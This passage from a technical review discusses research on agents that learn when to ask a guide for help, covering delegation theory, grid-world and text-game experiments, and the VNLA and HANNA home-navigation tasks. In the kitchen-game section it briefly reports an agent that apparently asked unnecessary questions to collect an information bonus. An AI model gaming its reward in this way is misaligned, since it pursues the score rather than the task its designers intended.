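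Trial and error alone can't guarantee this where mistakes are permanent. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an agent with two actions. One earns a reward of 1 each time, and the other leads to a trap, a state where the reward is always 0. In a second environment, the actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in cannot find out safely, so any algorithm does badly in at least one of them.

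Kosoy's agent can hand any decision to an advisor, which then acts in its place. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states, actions and hypotheses about how the world and the advisor behave, and that one of the hypotheses is true. The agent sees the full state at every step. The advisor never enters a trap, and in every state it chooses the best long-term action with probability at least $\epsilon > 0$. It may otherwise choose badly, so an agent that always delegates can still have high regret.

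In each round of the algorithm, the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might do the same under every hypothesis it still considers. If so, the action is safe, since the advisor avoids traps. If not, the agent delegates to the advisor and watches what it does. The agent drops any hypothesis that becomes too improbable, because otherwise a remote possibility could stop it from ever acting alone.

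The agent delegates when its remaining hypotheses make different predictions about the advisor, so what the advisor does is informative. The agent starts with limited uncertainty, $\ln N$ for $N$ equally likely hypotheses, and each delegation is expected to remove at least a certain amount of it. This is the main argument of the proof, and it limits how often the agent needs to delegate. If $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps that matter under the discount, average regret falls at least as fast as $h^{-1/4}$, and the number of delegations grows at most as fast as $h^{1/4}$. With a horizon 10,000 times longer, the bound on average regret is ten times smaller and the bound on delegations is ten times larger.

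These bounds describe very long runs. The version that holds whichever hypothesis is true also contains the factor $N^{3/2}$. With 99 hypotheses, one for each possible position of an apple that doesn't move, this factor is about 985. If the other factors are set to 1, a rough calculation shows that the horizon would have to reach about a trillion steps to cancel it. The algorithm may do much better than its bound, but Kosoy reports no experiments that test this.

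*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) drops the finite list of hypotheses. In its model, each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent has to maximise the product of these chances, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. The agent never observes these chances and learns only by asking a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation.

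Their first, negative result is that, in general, an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides possible situations into many small sections, each with its own right action, so an answer in one section doesn't help the agent in any other. An agent that asks too rarely never asks in most sections and has to guess there. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but over a long run these risks add up to near-certain catastrophe.

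To get a positive result, Plaut and colleagues restricted how complicated the mentor's policy can be, and required the agent to know the class of policies from which it comes. They also assumed what they call local generalization,

$$|\mu(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x - x'\|,$$

where $\mu$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, $L$ is a constant, and $x$ and $x'$ are two situations. In words, what the mentor would do in one situation is nearly as safe as the right action in a similar one.

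The algorithm uses a standard learning method that gives more weight to policies that have agreed with the mentor, and it asks occasionally to keep the weights up to date. It also asks whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended the agent's next action. The learning method limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits how much harm each can do. Together they make both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks approach zero as the planned run gets longer. Because the distance check depends on unfamiliarity rather than the agent's own doubt, it can make the agent ask for help even when it is confident and wrong, provided that the new situation registers as new.

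That paper dealt only with avoiding disaster, which an agent could often do by standing still. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the result to agents that also have to earn reward in a world their actions change permanently. They split regret into the loss from ending up in worse states than the mentor would and the loss from choosing worse actions in the states the agent reaches, and showed that an algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe keeps both small. They believe this is the first no-regret guarantee for such worlds with infinitely many states. Regret is measured against the mentor's performance, so an agent with a mediocre mentor may stay mediocre. Kosoy's agent, by contrast, can approach the best possible policy even if its advisor is often wrong.

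This generality requires many requests for help. Both regret and the number of requests are bounded by roughly $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. If we ignore constants, the bound allows about 100,000 requests in a run of one million steps with two dimensions, and about 530,000 with ten. Plaut and colleagues call the bounds "only barely sublinear" when $n$ is large and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

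### Where a household search breaks the assumptions

An agent looking for a mug in an unfamiliar home breaks several of these assumptions. It sees a camera image rather than the full state, so advice about one door may be useless at another that looks the same. The 2025 algorithm also needs a perfect way to measure how familiar a situation is, and its designers call detecting unfamiliar inputs a major open problem. An agent searching by camera would have to recognise that a house is new even when the corridor looks like one it has seen before.

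Kosoy's advisor helps by taking over, while the mentor in the other two papers shows the agent the exact next action. None of the proofs covers an agent that misunderstands directions given in words. The proofs also require help to be available at every step, and Kosoy's requires an advisor that never leads the agent into a trap, but real guides can be absent or mistaken.

Most simulated searches, however, have no traps. An agent that takes a wrong turn loses time but can walk back, so much of the harm the guarantees protect against arises only with physical robots, which can fall down stairs. The proofs also assign no penalty to a request. The 2025 paper treats regret and the number of requests as separate goals, and notes that it is unclear how to choose the trade-off if the two were combined. The proofs therefore can't settle whether a particular request is worth making, which the rule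 for the grid is meant to decide.

The guarantee that requests will become rare carries over least well to search tasks. It requires a mentor whose advice depends only on what the agent can see, so that the agent can eventually predict it. On the grid, the right directions depend on where the new apple is, which earlier answers don't help predict. If the penalty for asking is below 0.78, an agent there should still ask once per apple, even after a million apples. An agent also can't use answers from other houses to learn where the kitchen is in a house it has never entered.

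## Experiments in grid worlds and text games

An agent may need help because it lacks a skill or a fact. It can learn a skill by practice, after which its requests should become rare. But it has to keep asking for facts that change with every task, such as which of two suitcases holds a toy. Researchers can test both cases in grid worlds and text games, which are simple enough that they can run the same agent with its requests blocked, forced or answered at random, and see what difference the help makes.

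### Calling a trainer for the next move

*On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (Clouse, 1996), a dissertation at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, presents an early method of this kind called "Ask for help". As Kolb and colleagues describe it, the agent learns from reward and has an extra action that calls a trainer to choose its next move. The agent asks when it is unsure which action has the highest value. The trainer's choice replaces the agent's own, so the agent never has to interpret the help.

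Torrey and Taylor (2012), in *Towards Student/Teacher Learning in Sequential Decision Tasks*, reused a 20-by-20 maze from Clouse's work to test the opposite arrangement, in which the guide decides when to give advice. Their guides were programs with only 20 episodes of practice. Some gave advice with a probability that was the same everywhere in the maze and shrank over time. Others compared their own practice in each part of the maze with the learner's, and stopped advising where the learner had caught up. Both kinds of guide helped learners reach the goal in fewer steps than learners without a guide, but the selective guides gave about a hundredth as much advice, so most of the other guides' advice was unnecessary. However, a selective guide has to know how experienced the learner is in each part of the maze. The learner is better placed to know this, which is a reason to let it ask for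 advice.

Later designers kept Clouse's uncertainty trigger in other forms. In *Ask-AC*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe agents that ask when their value estimates for different actions are too close together, or when those estimates vary too much. They object that the threshold depends on the size of the values in each task, so designers can set it only after a lot of testing. For example, multiplying every reward by ten would make the gaps between values ten times larger, and an agent with the old threshold would ask less often in what is really the same task.

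### Asking at a set cost

Li and colleagues avoided a threshold by letting their film-question program learn from reward whether to ask. If $c$ is the cost of a question, the rewards are:

| | Asks first | Answers at once |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | $1 - c$ | $1$ |
| Wrong answer | $-1 - c$ | $-1$ |

Asking a question can never improve a program's score when the penalty for asking is 2, the highest the researchers tried, because a program that asks and then answers correctly scores -1, the same as one that guesses wrongly.

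The researchers compared three kinds of student. A "good" student had every relevant fact and a clearly worded question, a "poor" one had missing facts or a misspelled question, and a "medium" one was in each situation half the time. How often a good student asked for help depended on both what the guide could offer and the penalty for asking. It had no need to ask a guide that could only clear up a spelling mistake, but it did ask one that would give away the answer, as long as the penalty was small.

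Li and colleagues got better results by training the program to answer for eight rounds before letting it learn when to ask. This fits the theory, because a program that can't yet use a reply gains nothing by asking for one. They kept the best of five runs for each task, so their results may be better than what this training usually achieves.

### A gate that opens and closes

Kolb and colleagues studied how an agent's requests change as it learns a skill. They used BabyAI, a set of 19 levels of grid-world tasks with instructions in simple English. The agent sees a seven-by-seven square of cells in front of it. On GoToObj, the easiest level, it has to go to the only object in the room, given an instruction such as "Go to the purple ball". PutNextLocal is harder and has tasks such as "Put the grey key next to the red box".

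Their guide came from *Mastering emergent language* (Mul, Bouchacourt and Bruni, 2019), which aimed to build a guide whose language nobody had to write. The researchers first trained an expert by reward and recorded its moves, then trained the guide to imitate them. The guide's network has a bottleneck in the middle, where the part that receives the view of the room can pass only a two-word message to the part that chooses the action. Each word is one of three tokens, so there are nine possible messages, and they acquire a use only through training.

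The messages were close to orders for the next move. On PutNextLocal, for instance, the guide always took the same action after one particular message. When Mul and colleagues paired the guide with new agents and sent them a message at every step, the agents learned faster on all six levels they tried. With one exception, the messages tended to influence the agents' actions less as training went on.

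This guide receives the same view and instruction as the agent, so it contributes only its experience, and an agent with enough practice could do without it. The experiment is therefore a good model of a learner who eventually stops needing a guide, but a poor model of a stranger asking for directions in an unfamiliar house.

Kolb and colleagues added a gate to the agent, a small network that takes in the agent's summary of what it sees and remembers at each step and outputs 1 to ask or 0 not to. The navigation policy receives the guide's message if the agent asks and a row of zeros if it doesn't. Each request adds a penalty $\lambda$ to the agent's loss. After searching over values, the researchers kept the penalty at 0.3 for GoToObj but lowered it to 0.05 for PutNextLocal, which raises the break-even probability calculated earlier from about 0.74 to about 0.95.

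They set the gate to start open so that the agent would learn how useful the messages were before the penalty for using them led it to use fewer. This serves the same purpose as the early bonus in the *Roadmap*, without adding a reward that someone has to remove later.

Over seven runs on GoToObj, the agent at first asked for help at every step and learned as fast as an agent with constant guidance. Around epoch 10 (an epoch is one round of training), it began asking for help less often. Its success rate dipped between epochs 10 and 30, then recovered to nearly perfect. From about epoch 50, the agent chose roughly 80% of its actions without help. An agent trained without a guide also ended up solving nearly every task, so help sped up learning on this level but did not raise the final success rate.

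### Forcing the gate

Ordinary runs don't show whether an agent asks for help at the right steps. Suppose, with invented figures, that its average loss is 0.5 on steps where it asks and 0.1 on steps where it doesn't. The loss could be higher because asking does harm or because the agent asks on harder steps. The test described earlier, in which Kolb and colleagues forced the opposite choice on the same steps, can distinguish these explanations. If blocking a request raises the loss from 0.5 to 1.5, while forcing help on the other steps leaves it near 0.1, the agent is asking at the right steps.

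The trained agent showed this pattern. Only the gate changed between the two measurements, so the difference in loss comes from the message and doesn't just reflect which steps were hard.

The researchers also forced the gate open or closed throughout and counted how often the agent chose the same action as the expert. During the part of training when the agent still asked at every step, its accuracy with help rose steeply, but its accuracy without help hardly changed. This supports their explanation that the dip occurred because the navigation policy had to adjust to losing guidance it had always had.

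Accuracy without help later caught up, and in many runs it ended higher than accuracy with the gate forced open, so unrequested guidance was making the agent worse. Kolb and colleagues suspect that the policy, having learned with the gate mostly closed, is no longer adapted to receiving messages and that they now disrupt it, but they didn't test this explanation. If it is right, someone who interrupts such an agent to correct it may do more harm than good, unless its training also included unrequested messages.

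The agent asked for help most at the very end of a task, often when it was beside the target, and somewhat more at the start than in the middle. Certainty is valuable beside the target because turning towards the object finishes the task, while a wrong turn wastes two moves. The agent soon stopped asking before moves straight ahead.

On average, the agent asked for help far more often when the target was on its left than on its right, though in some runs it asked more often about right turns. Kolb and colleagues suggest that the agent has trouble telling the two turns apart, and that asking whenever one particular turn looks promising covers all the doubtful cases. An observer who treated each request as a sign of uncertainty would wrongly conclude that the agent understood right turns better.

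Many of these findings also held on PutNextLocal, but the agent overfitted heavily to its training examples there, so GoToObj provides stronger evidence.

### Learning what to ask

With a gate, the guide decides what to tell the agent. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Asking for Knowledge*, trained agents to choose the words of the question as well. In Q-BabyAI, their extension of BabyAI, a question consists of a function word such as "where's", an adjective and a noun, taken from lists of 2, 22 and 24 words. The list lengths give 1,056 possible combinations, compared with seven physical actions. In Q-TextWorld, a set of text games about collecting and cutting ingredients in a kitchen, the list lengths give 11,970 possible three-word commands, some of them questions and some physical actions. Few of these combinations help with any given task, and the agent gets no reward for a good question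 until it has also used the answer.

The guide answers any question it has a fact for, even if the fact is irrelevant to the task. An agent looking for Mary's toy can just as easily find out about Tim's. The simulator shuffles names, colours and positions for every task, so the agent can't memorise the answers.

Liu, Yuan and colleagues gave their agent three aids:

- **A notebook.** It groups answers that resemble one another in wording, and the agent reads only the group that contains its instruction.
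- **A restriction on words.** The agent can use only adjectives and nouns that already appear in that group. If it asks what Mary's toy is and learns that it is a ball, it can then ask where the ball is.
- **A bonus.** The agent receives extra reward when an answer adds something new to the group.

The four basic tasks in Q-BabyAI gave these average success rates, in percent:

| Task | Cannot ask | Can ask, no aids | Can ask, all three aids |
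|---|---|---|---|
| Open the suitcase with the right toy | 50.5 | 49.8 | 100.0 |
| Reach a square without stepping on dangerous tiles | 68.3 | 73.8 | 100.0 |
| Find someone's favourite toy in nine rooms | 98.9 | 99.3 | 100.0 |
| Find which of three keys opens a door | 99.7 | 85.3 | 100.0 |

In the suitcase task, opening the wrong one of two suitcases ends the attempt, so an agent that doesn't ask succeeds half the time by luck. Being able to ask made no difference to agents without the aids. In the tasks examined for question quality, those agents learned not to ask anything. In the search through nine rooms, an agent can succeed without asking if it keeps searching, but asking cut the average number of steps from 30.2 to 16.8. Counting only successes would have hidden nearly all of that benefit.

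The aids depended on one another. When any one was removed, success in the suitcase task fell back to about 50%, because that task requires the agent to ask several linked questions. Success fell less in tasks that needed only one question.

The researchers then combined the basic tasks. The agent with all three aids succeeded in at least 90% of attempts at five of the six pairs, but every agent failed completely at the sixth, which required avoiding dangerous tiles and finding the right key. With three or four tasks combined, no agent succeeded in more than 5% of attempts. Skill at asking also transferred poorly. After training on other pairs, the agent managed the suitcase and tile tasks together in 22.1% of attempts, compared with 90.3% after training on that pair.

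In the kitchen games, asking with all the aids raised success from 24.0% to 61.9% when the agent had to collect two ingredients. When it also had to cut both of them correctly, no agent ever succeeded. The agent with the aids still learned to earn more reward, and Liu, Yuan and colleagues suspect that it was asking unnecessary questions to collect the bonus. Only new information earns a bonus, so an agent gains nothing by repeating a question, but it can still collect bonuses by asking about one ingredient after another, and the kitchen contains many more things to ask about than the BabyAI rooms.

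### Questions with true-or-false answers

Murphy, Mosesov and colleagues (2022), in *Ask Before You Act*, limited the guide's answers instead. Before every move, their agent makes a statement such as "green goal is north", and the guide replies "true" or "false". The agent can't stay silent, so it chooses only what to ask. In training it earned a reward of 0.2 for any grammatical statement that identified one object present, even if the statement was false, and lost 0.2 for an ungrammatical one. The researchers had already trained its language component on every sentence that the small grammar allows.

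The agent learned in a world of two rooms separated by a door and then moved to one with four larger rooms. Its average reward in the new world was 0.711, compared with 0.202 for an agent that couldn't ask for help. This looks like strong evidence that asking helps an agent in unfamiliar places.

Murphy and colleagues also ran the test with random answers, and the agent's average reward fell from 0.711 to 0.565. It still kept about 70% of its advantage over the agent that couldn't ask, as calculated from the reported averages. The two agents differed in more than access to information, because one had an additional trained language component and received extra rewards during training. Both also kept learning during the test, so the asking agent may have learned to ignore the random replies. The drop in reward does suggest that true answers helped, but it rests on seven runs with widely varying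 results. A second version of the agent, which fed the answers into its vision network differently, depended on them more, and its reward fell from 0.504 to 0.258 when they were random.

The agent's own questions are another reason for caution. Most were about the green goal, which was the safest way to avoid a penalty because the goal was the only object present in every world. Sometimes the agent asked whether the goal was to the south, was told that it was, and turned south, but at other times it seemed to ignore the reply. Murphy and colleagues tried to tie actions more closely to questions by rewarding a statistical link between them, but the calculation was too slow.

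### Dependence on the guide

An agent may also ask sensibly and follow the answers, yet come to depend on them. Li and colleagues measured this in a separate experiment, in which the program learned to answer from examples and the researchers controlled whether it asked for help. In one task, it could ask which stored fact was relevant to a question. A program that always asked during training answered 98.5% of test questions correctly when it could still ask, but only 71.6% when it couldn't. A program that had never asked during training did better without help, answering 88.3% correctly.

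Practicing both with and without help removed most of this harm. A program that asked for help in half of its training examples scored 98.5% with help and 87.0% without it. Kolb and colleagues' gate gave the agent similar practice as it closed, but that agent chose which steps to attempt alone.

Liu, Chen and colleagues faced a more severe version of the problem, because their guide takes over from the agent, as Clouse's trainer did. The agent first chooses between asking and acting. If it asks, the guide names an action and the agent carries it out. Good actions from the guide bring good rewards, so the agent can learn to keep asking without ever learning to choose well itself.

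To fix this, they add a loss for every situation in which the agent has asked for help. One part of the loss trains the navigation policy to choose the guide's action, and the other trains the help policy not to ask again in that situation.

That creates the opposite risk, since the loss also discourages requests the agent still needs. The researchers therefore added a component that compares the reward the agent expected in past situations with the reward it received. Where the two differ widely, training makes a request more likely again. In one test, the agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart, and after 100,000 steps the pole doubled in length without warning. An agent with this component adapted quickly, while one without it took a long time to regain its earlier performance. The comparison can detect when an agent is confident but wrong, which a trigger based on doubt misses, but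 only after the agent has failed for a while.

### What simple worlds can and cannot test

The forced gate, the random answers and the blocked questions each change only one part of the test, so they can show that help caused a result, which a higher success rate can't do by itself. This mattered in the experiment with true-or-false questions, where most of the improvement didn't depend on what the guide said.

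But these agents hardly have to perceive anything. In the BabyAI experiments, the agent receives a code for what each visible cell contains, and a text game names the objects in the room, so the agent never has to tell a towel from a curtain. An agent with a camera may be lost because it has misread what it sees, and training a help policy on error-free descriptions gives it no practice at detecting such mistakes.

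The language is just as simple, consisting of nine messages, three-word questions or the replies "true" and "false". To test how much this matters, Li and colleagues paid online workers to write the film questions and the replies. When the program lacked a fact it needed, asking raised its accuracy from 30.8% to 79.7%. With scripted replies, the program that asked had reached 88.4%. Human wording may have caused the difference, but so may the smaller training set, which had about 10,000 human dialogues compared with about 180,000 scripted ones. The program's own questions still followed fixed templates, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would understand questions an agent had worded itself.

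## Experiments in photographed homes: asking learned by imitation

In two studies from 2019, agents learned by imitation to ask for directions in photographs of real homes, where an agent can misread what it sees. Nguyen and colleagues' task was VNLA (Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance), and Nguyen and Daumé's was HANNA ("Help, Anna!"). In both, agents that learned when to ask did better than agents that asked at random. The VNLA agent followed its guide's replies almost perfectly, but the HANNA agent often went wrong after asking.

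### The Matterport3D simulator

Both tasks use Matterport3D, a collection of 10,800 panoramic photographs of 90 buildings, including houses, apartments, hotels and offices. Each panorama combines 18 images taken from one spot at about the height of a standing person. Neighbouring spots are 2.25 metres apart on average. Anderson, Wu and colleagues (2017) turned the collection into a simulator in *Vision-and-Language Navigation: Interpreting visually-grounded navigation instructions in real environments*.

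The agent can stand only where the camera stood. The simulator treats these viewpoints as points in a graph and links two if a robot could move between them. To find the links, the researchers traced straight lines through 3D models of the buildings, dropped links longer than 5 metres, and checked the result by hand because the models miss some windows and mirrors. The average graph has 117 viewpoints, each with about four neighbours. The agent moves by jumping from one panorama to the next, and the jump always succeeds, so the agent can't bump into a chair or drift off course.

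Photographs give the agent more variety than computer-drawn homes, which reuse a small stock of objects. In Matterport3D, almost every coffee mug is different. But Anderson, Wu and colleagues also list biases in the dataset. Most of the homes are spotless, many are luxurious, and they contain hardly any people or animals. The photographers also tended to choose spots with a wide view, so a robot in a corner would often see less than the photographs show.

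The same researchers paid online workers to write directions for 7,189 routes through these buildings, three sets for each route. In the resulting task, Room-to-Room (R2R), the agent gets one set of directions at the start, can't ask for more, and has to stop within 3 metres of the end of the route. The researchers' own agent succeeded in 20.4% of the test tasks, all in unseen buildings, while people succeeded in 86.4%. R2R matters here because the HANNA guides reuse its directions and because it measures how well agents can follow human directions.

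### VNLA: a guide that describes the next four moves

A VNLA task names an object and a kind of room, as in "Find a pillow in one of the bedrooms". The tasks cover 289 kinds of object and 26 kinds of room. The agent can turn left or right by 30 degrees, look up or down, go forward, or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 2 metres of a viewpoint next to the right object.

When the agent asks for help, the guide describes the next $k$ best actions, with $k$ set to 4. The guide's program swaps each action for a stock phrase and merges repeats, so that two right turns become "turn 60 degrees right". The number of requests the agent may make is

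$$B = \frac{\hat{T}\,\tau}{k},$$

where $\hat{T}$ is the number of steps allowed for the task and $\tau$ is the share of those steps that the guide's answers may cover. Nguyen and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.4. In the longest tasks, which allow 25 steps, the budget is $25 \times 0.4 / 4 = 2.5$ requests. Since an agent can't ask two and a half times, the program gives it two or three with equal probability. In the tests, the program estimates $\hat{T}$ from how many actions it took to get between the same two kinds of room in training, so the time limit does not reveal the length of the actual route.

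The navigation teacher is A*, a standard route-planning algorithm. Microsoft's *HELP! Training assistive indoor agents to ask for assistance via imitation learning* gives this as one reason for choosing imitation, since demonstrations by people can be expensive and the algorithm provides them at no extra cost.

### One training step

Suppose the agent is looking for a towel in the kitchen and is standing in an unfamiliar hallway with two requests left. One step of training then goes as follows:

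1. The agent receives the camera image, and the navigation policy computes a tentative probability for each of the six actions.
2. The help policy takes in the image, these tentative probabilities, the internal state of the navigation network and the number of requests left. It outputs a probability of asking.
3. The help teacher, which applies fixed rules, decides whether the agent asks. During training its decision takes effect whatever the help policy prefers.
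4. If the decision is to ask, the program puts the guide's sentence in front of the original goal. The agent's instruction becomes "turn 60 degrees right, go forward, turn left", followed by "find a towel in the kitchen".
5. The navigation policy runs a second time with this instruction and computes its final probabilities.
6. The navigation teacher names the best move. If the agent has asked within the last four steps, it makes that move. Otherwise it draws a move from its own final probabilities.
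7. The algorithm adjusts both policies to make the teachers' choices more probable, and the agent moves on.

The help policy uses the tentative probabilities to check how sure the agent would be without help. The second run is necessary because the sentence may change what the agent should do.

In step 6, the training teacher in effect controls the agent for $k$ steps after each request, which prevents a conflict between teacher and guide. Suppose the guide says "turn left, go forward" and the agent turns right by mistake. The best move is now to turn back, which the guide's sentence doesn't mention. If the teacher kept correcting the agent, the training examples would pair the sentence with moves that contradict it, and the agent might learn to ignore the guide. With the teacher in control, every sentence is paired with the moves it describes. However, as is usual with behaviour cloning,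 the agent never practises recovering from a misread direction. Nguyen and colleagues leave that problem for later work.

### Five rules for when to ask

The help teacher marks a request as right if any of these rules applies:

- **Off course.** The agent is more than 8 metres from the shortest path.
- **Confused.** Its tentative probabilities are close to even.
- **Stuck.** It has stayed at the same viewpoint for the last nine steps.
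- **Running out of time.** It has at least as many requests left as steps.
- **Leaving the goal.** It is at the goal, but its most probable action is to go forward.

Under the confusion rule, the agent counts as confused when the entropy of its tentative probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, is less than 1 below the highest possible value. If we use natural logarithms, the maximum for six actions is about 1.79, so the agent is confused above about 0.79 (our calculation, not a figure from the paper). An even split among three actions has an entropy of 1.10 and counts as confusion, but an even split between two has an entropy of 0.69 and does not, even if only one of the two leads to the towel.

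Nguyen and colleagues compared the learned help policy with four other ways of asking. Each agent used the same way of asking in training and in the test.

| When the agent asks | Success in training homes (%) | Success in unseen homes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| At the start, until the budget is gone | 40.3 | 20.0 |
| At random steps | 43.0 | 25.1 |
| When the learned policy decides | 52.1 | 34.5 |
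| When the rule-based teacher decides | 52.3 | 35.0 |

Asking helped more in unseen homes, as expected, since the agent can't rely on memory there. Asking at well-chosen times added 9.5 percentage points over asking at random times. Microsoft describes this result as an improvement of about 38%, which is the relative gain.

Asking at the start is a weak baseline because the answers overlap. An agent that asks at steps 1, 2 and 3 hears about the next four moves each time, so the three answers cover only steps 1 to 6. Three well-spaced requests would cover twelve steps. The strategy's poor result therefore doesn't show that early help has little value. The learned agent also asked early, making more than half of its requests in the first fifth of its steps, and this tendency was stronger in unseen homes. Early asking fits the grid calculation, in which a request is worth most before the search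 begins. But the rules may also produce it mechanically, because an agent that has just arrived in a strange house is likely to be confused, and the confusion rule doesn't save requests for worse moments.

### Which rules mattered

The off-course and leaving-the-goal rules require the map and the object's location, so only the teacher used during training can apply them. An agent can learn to imitate them only by recognizing visual signs that it has gone wrong. The other three rules use information the agent also has during the test, so a programmer could build them in without any learning.

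Nguyen and colleagues tested the two groups of rules separately. With only the rules that need the map, the success rate in unseen homes was between 5.6% and 8.8%, depending on how far the agent could stray before the off-course rule applied, which is hardly different from never asking. With only the other three rules, it was 35.5%, slightly more than the 34.5% for all five. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from rules that can be applied without training a network.

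One reason is that by the end of training the agent has memorised the training tasks and rarely strays, so the off-course rule almost never marks a request as right. The help policy sees few examples of the agent being lost and learns not to ask, even though the agent still needs help in houses it has never seen. Nguyen and colleagues also blame the small number of buildings, and expect the map-based rules to be more useful with a larger collection.

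### How the simulator eases the task

The "forward" action gives the VNLA agent some help without its asking. In the original R2R simulator, going forward takes the agent to the neighbouring viewpoint closest to the centre of its view. In VNLA, if the next viewpoint on the shortest path lies within 30 degrees of the centre, the agent goes there even if another viewpoint is closer. An agent facing two doorways that are close together therefore goes through the correct one whenever it moves forward.

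Nguyen and colleagues made the change so that the navigation teacher would never recommend a move away from the shortest path, but it also applies during testing. Because it applies to every agent in the table, including the one that never asks, the comparison between ways of asking is still fair. However, the success rates are probably higher than they would be if the agent had to choose its own doorway, which makes them hard to compare with results from other tasks.

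The photographs can also make some objects easier to find. Mirrors were the easiest in the training homes. They tend to hang in small rooms, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that they always reflect the camera that took the pictures. Armchairs and fireplaces, which vary a lot in shape and colour, were among the hardest.

The agent learned something about objects as well as rooms. When the researchers removed the room from the request, leaving only "Find a pillow", an agent trained with room names succeeded in 41.6% of tasks in unseen homes. An agent trained on requests without room names, but asking for help at random, succeeded in 33.4%. These rates are higher than those in the table because any pillow in the house now counts.

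### HANNA: guides who know only some routes

The VNLA guide is always present, knows the whole building and uses a handful of stock phrases. Nguyen and Daumé wanted something closer to asking a local, so their guides stand at fixed places and know only certain routes. The agent can ask for help only within 2 metres of the start of a route. People wrote the directions, which come from R2R.

When the agent asks for help, the guide picks the nearby route that passes closest to the goal and the point where the agent should leave it. The simulator puts the agent at the start of the route and turns its camera the right way. The agent then receives written directions for the whole route and a picture of the view at the point where it should leave. It has to compare what it sees with the picture, because the directions may continue past that point. When it leaves the route, at the right place or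 not, it also receives a picture of the view at the goal.

Nguyen and Daumé compare this to travelling by subway, with short walks between lines. An average HANNA building has 125 viewpoints, and writing separate directions for every trip between two of them would take 15,500 sets. The researchers prove that far fewer are enough if the agent can change routes, as a subway passenger changes lines. They arrange the viewpoints in a tree and write directions from each one to those that are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on steps closer to the root, and back again, so any trip takes only a few legs. Putting 125 viewpoints into the formula from their proof gives at most about 1,740 sets. The proof assumes that the agent follows every leg perfectly. The actual buildings have about 211 routes each, which the R2R researchers had picked at random.

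HANNA has no budget and no penalty for asking. The agent has 50 steps per test task and can ask whenever it is near a guide. When it moves forward, it has to choose among the neighbouring viewpoints itself.

### Judging a request after the search is over

In VNLA, the help teacher judges each step as it happens. Nguyen and Daumé wanted the teacher to recognise a lost agent, which they define as one that will not get any closer to its target later in the search. Nobody can know that until the search is over, so their retrospective teacher waits for the agent to finish, then looks at the whole path and labels every step at once.

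In an invented example, the agent is 12, 9, 6, 8 and 8 metres from its target at successive steps. The teacher does not label the agent as lost at the first two steps, because it will still get closer. From the third step on, the agent never gets closer again, so the teacher labels it as lost. A teacher that judged each step by distance alone would miss that the agent needed help at the third step, when it was nearest to its target.

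The teacher marks a request as right if the agent hasn't asked at that viewpoint before and is either lost or both unsure and wrong. The agent is unsure if its probabilities are spread out, and wrong if its most probable move is not the teacher's. The rule for unsure agents is stricter than VNLA's confusion rule, because it excludes an agent that is about to make the right move.

The help network also has a reason classifier, which predicts which of the conditions hold at each step: lost, unsure and wrong, or not yet asked here. This is meant to make the requests more accurate and easier to interpret. In unseen homes, the classifier was right 76.9% of the time when it predicted that the agent was lost. However, it missed more than half of the steps at which the agent was lost, so the absence of this prediction is only weak evidence that the agent is not lost.

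A further addition to the training deals with going round in circles. An agent that takes a wrong turn at a viewpoint is likely to take it again when it comes back, since the view is the same. Nguyen and Daumé add a second term to the navigation loss:

$$L_{\text{nav}} = -\log \pi(a^*) + \frac{\alpha}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \log \pi(a)$$

Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability the agent gives to move $a$, $a^*$ is the teacher's move, and $A$ is the set of wrong moves the agent has already made at this viewpoint under the same instruction. The first term is the usual imitation loss. The second gets smaller as the agent gives less probability to its old mistakes. Its weight is $\alpha$, which is 1 for the final agent. The loss omits the second term when $A$ is empty.

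### What HANNA found

The paper reports two sets of results. In the main evaluation, the program ran tasks in groups of 32, and whenever one agent began or finished following a route, every agent in the group lost part of its memory. The memory loss happened to help agents escape from loops, but it made each result depend on which tasks shared a group. Nguyen and Daumé therefore repeated the tests one task at a time and recommend those figures, which are the second number in each cell of the table below.

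| When the agent asks | Success in unseen homes (%) | Requests per task in unseen homes | Success in training homes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 8.1 / 8.1 | 0 / 0 | 17.2 / 17.2 |
| At random | 37.1 / 36.0 | 6.8 / 6.6 | 82.7 / 78.4 |
| Every five steps | 34.4 / 33.6 | 7.1 / 7.1 | 87.4 / 86.6 |
| When the learned policy decides | 47.5 / 45.4 | 5.8 / 4.4 | 88.4 / 86.7 |
| Same, with replies followed perfectly | 83.6 / 79.0 | 3.2 / 3.0 | 91.0 / 90.2 |

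In unseen homes, the learned policy led to more successes with fewer requests than asking every five steps, but in the training homes it had almost no advantage. The tables also show a large gap between real and perfect following in unseen homes. The paper's discussion swaps these results, placing the large gap in the training homes and the small gap between asking policies in unseen homes.

The comparison slightly favours the learned policy, because the researchers had to halve the penalty for repeated mistakes for agents with simpler ways of asking, whose training collapsed under the full penalty. This can't explain the whole advantage, since an agent with the learned policy and no such penalty still succeeded in 41.9% of tasks in the recommended evaluation, compared with 36.0% for random asking. Adding the penalty raised the learned policy's success rate to 45.4% and cut the share of requests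 made at a viewpoint where the agent had already asked during the same task from 39.9% to 10.8%.

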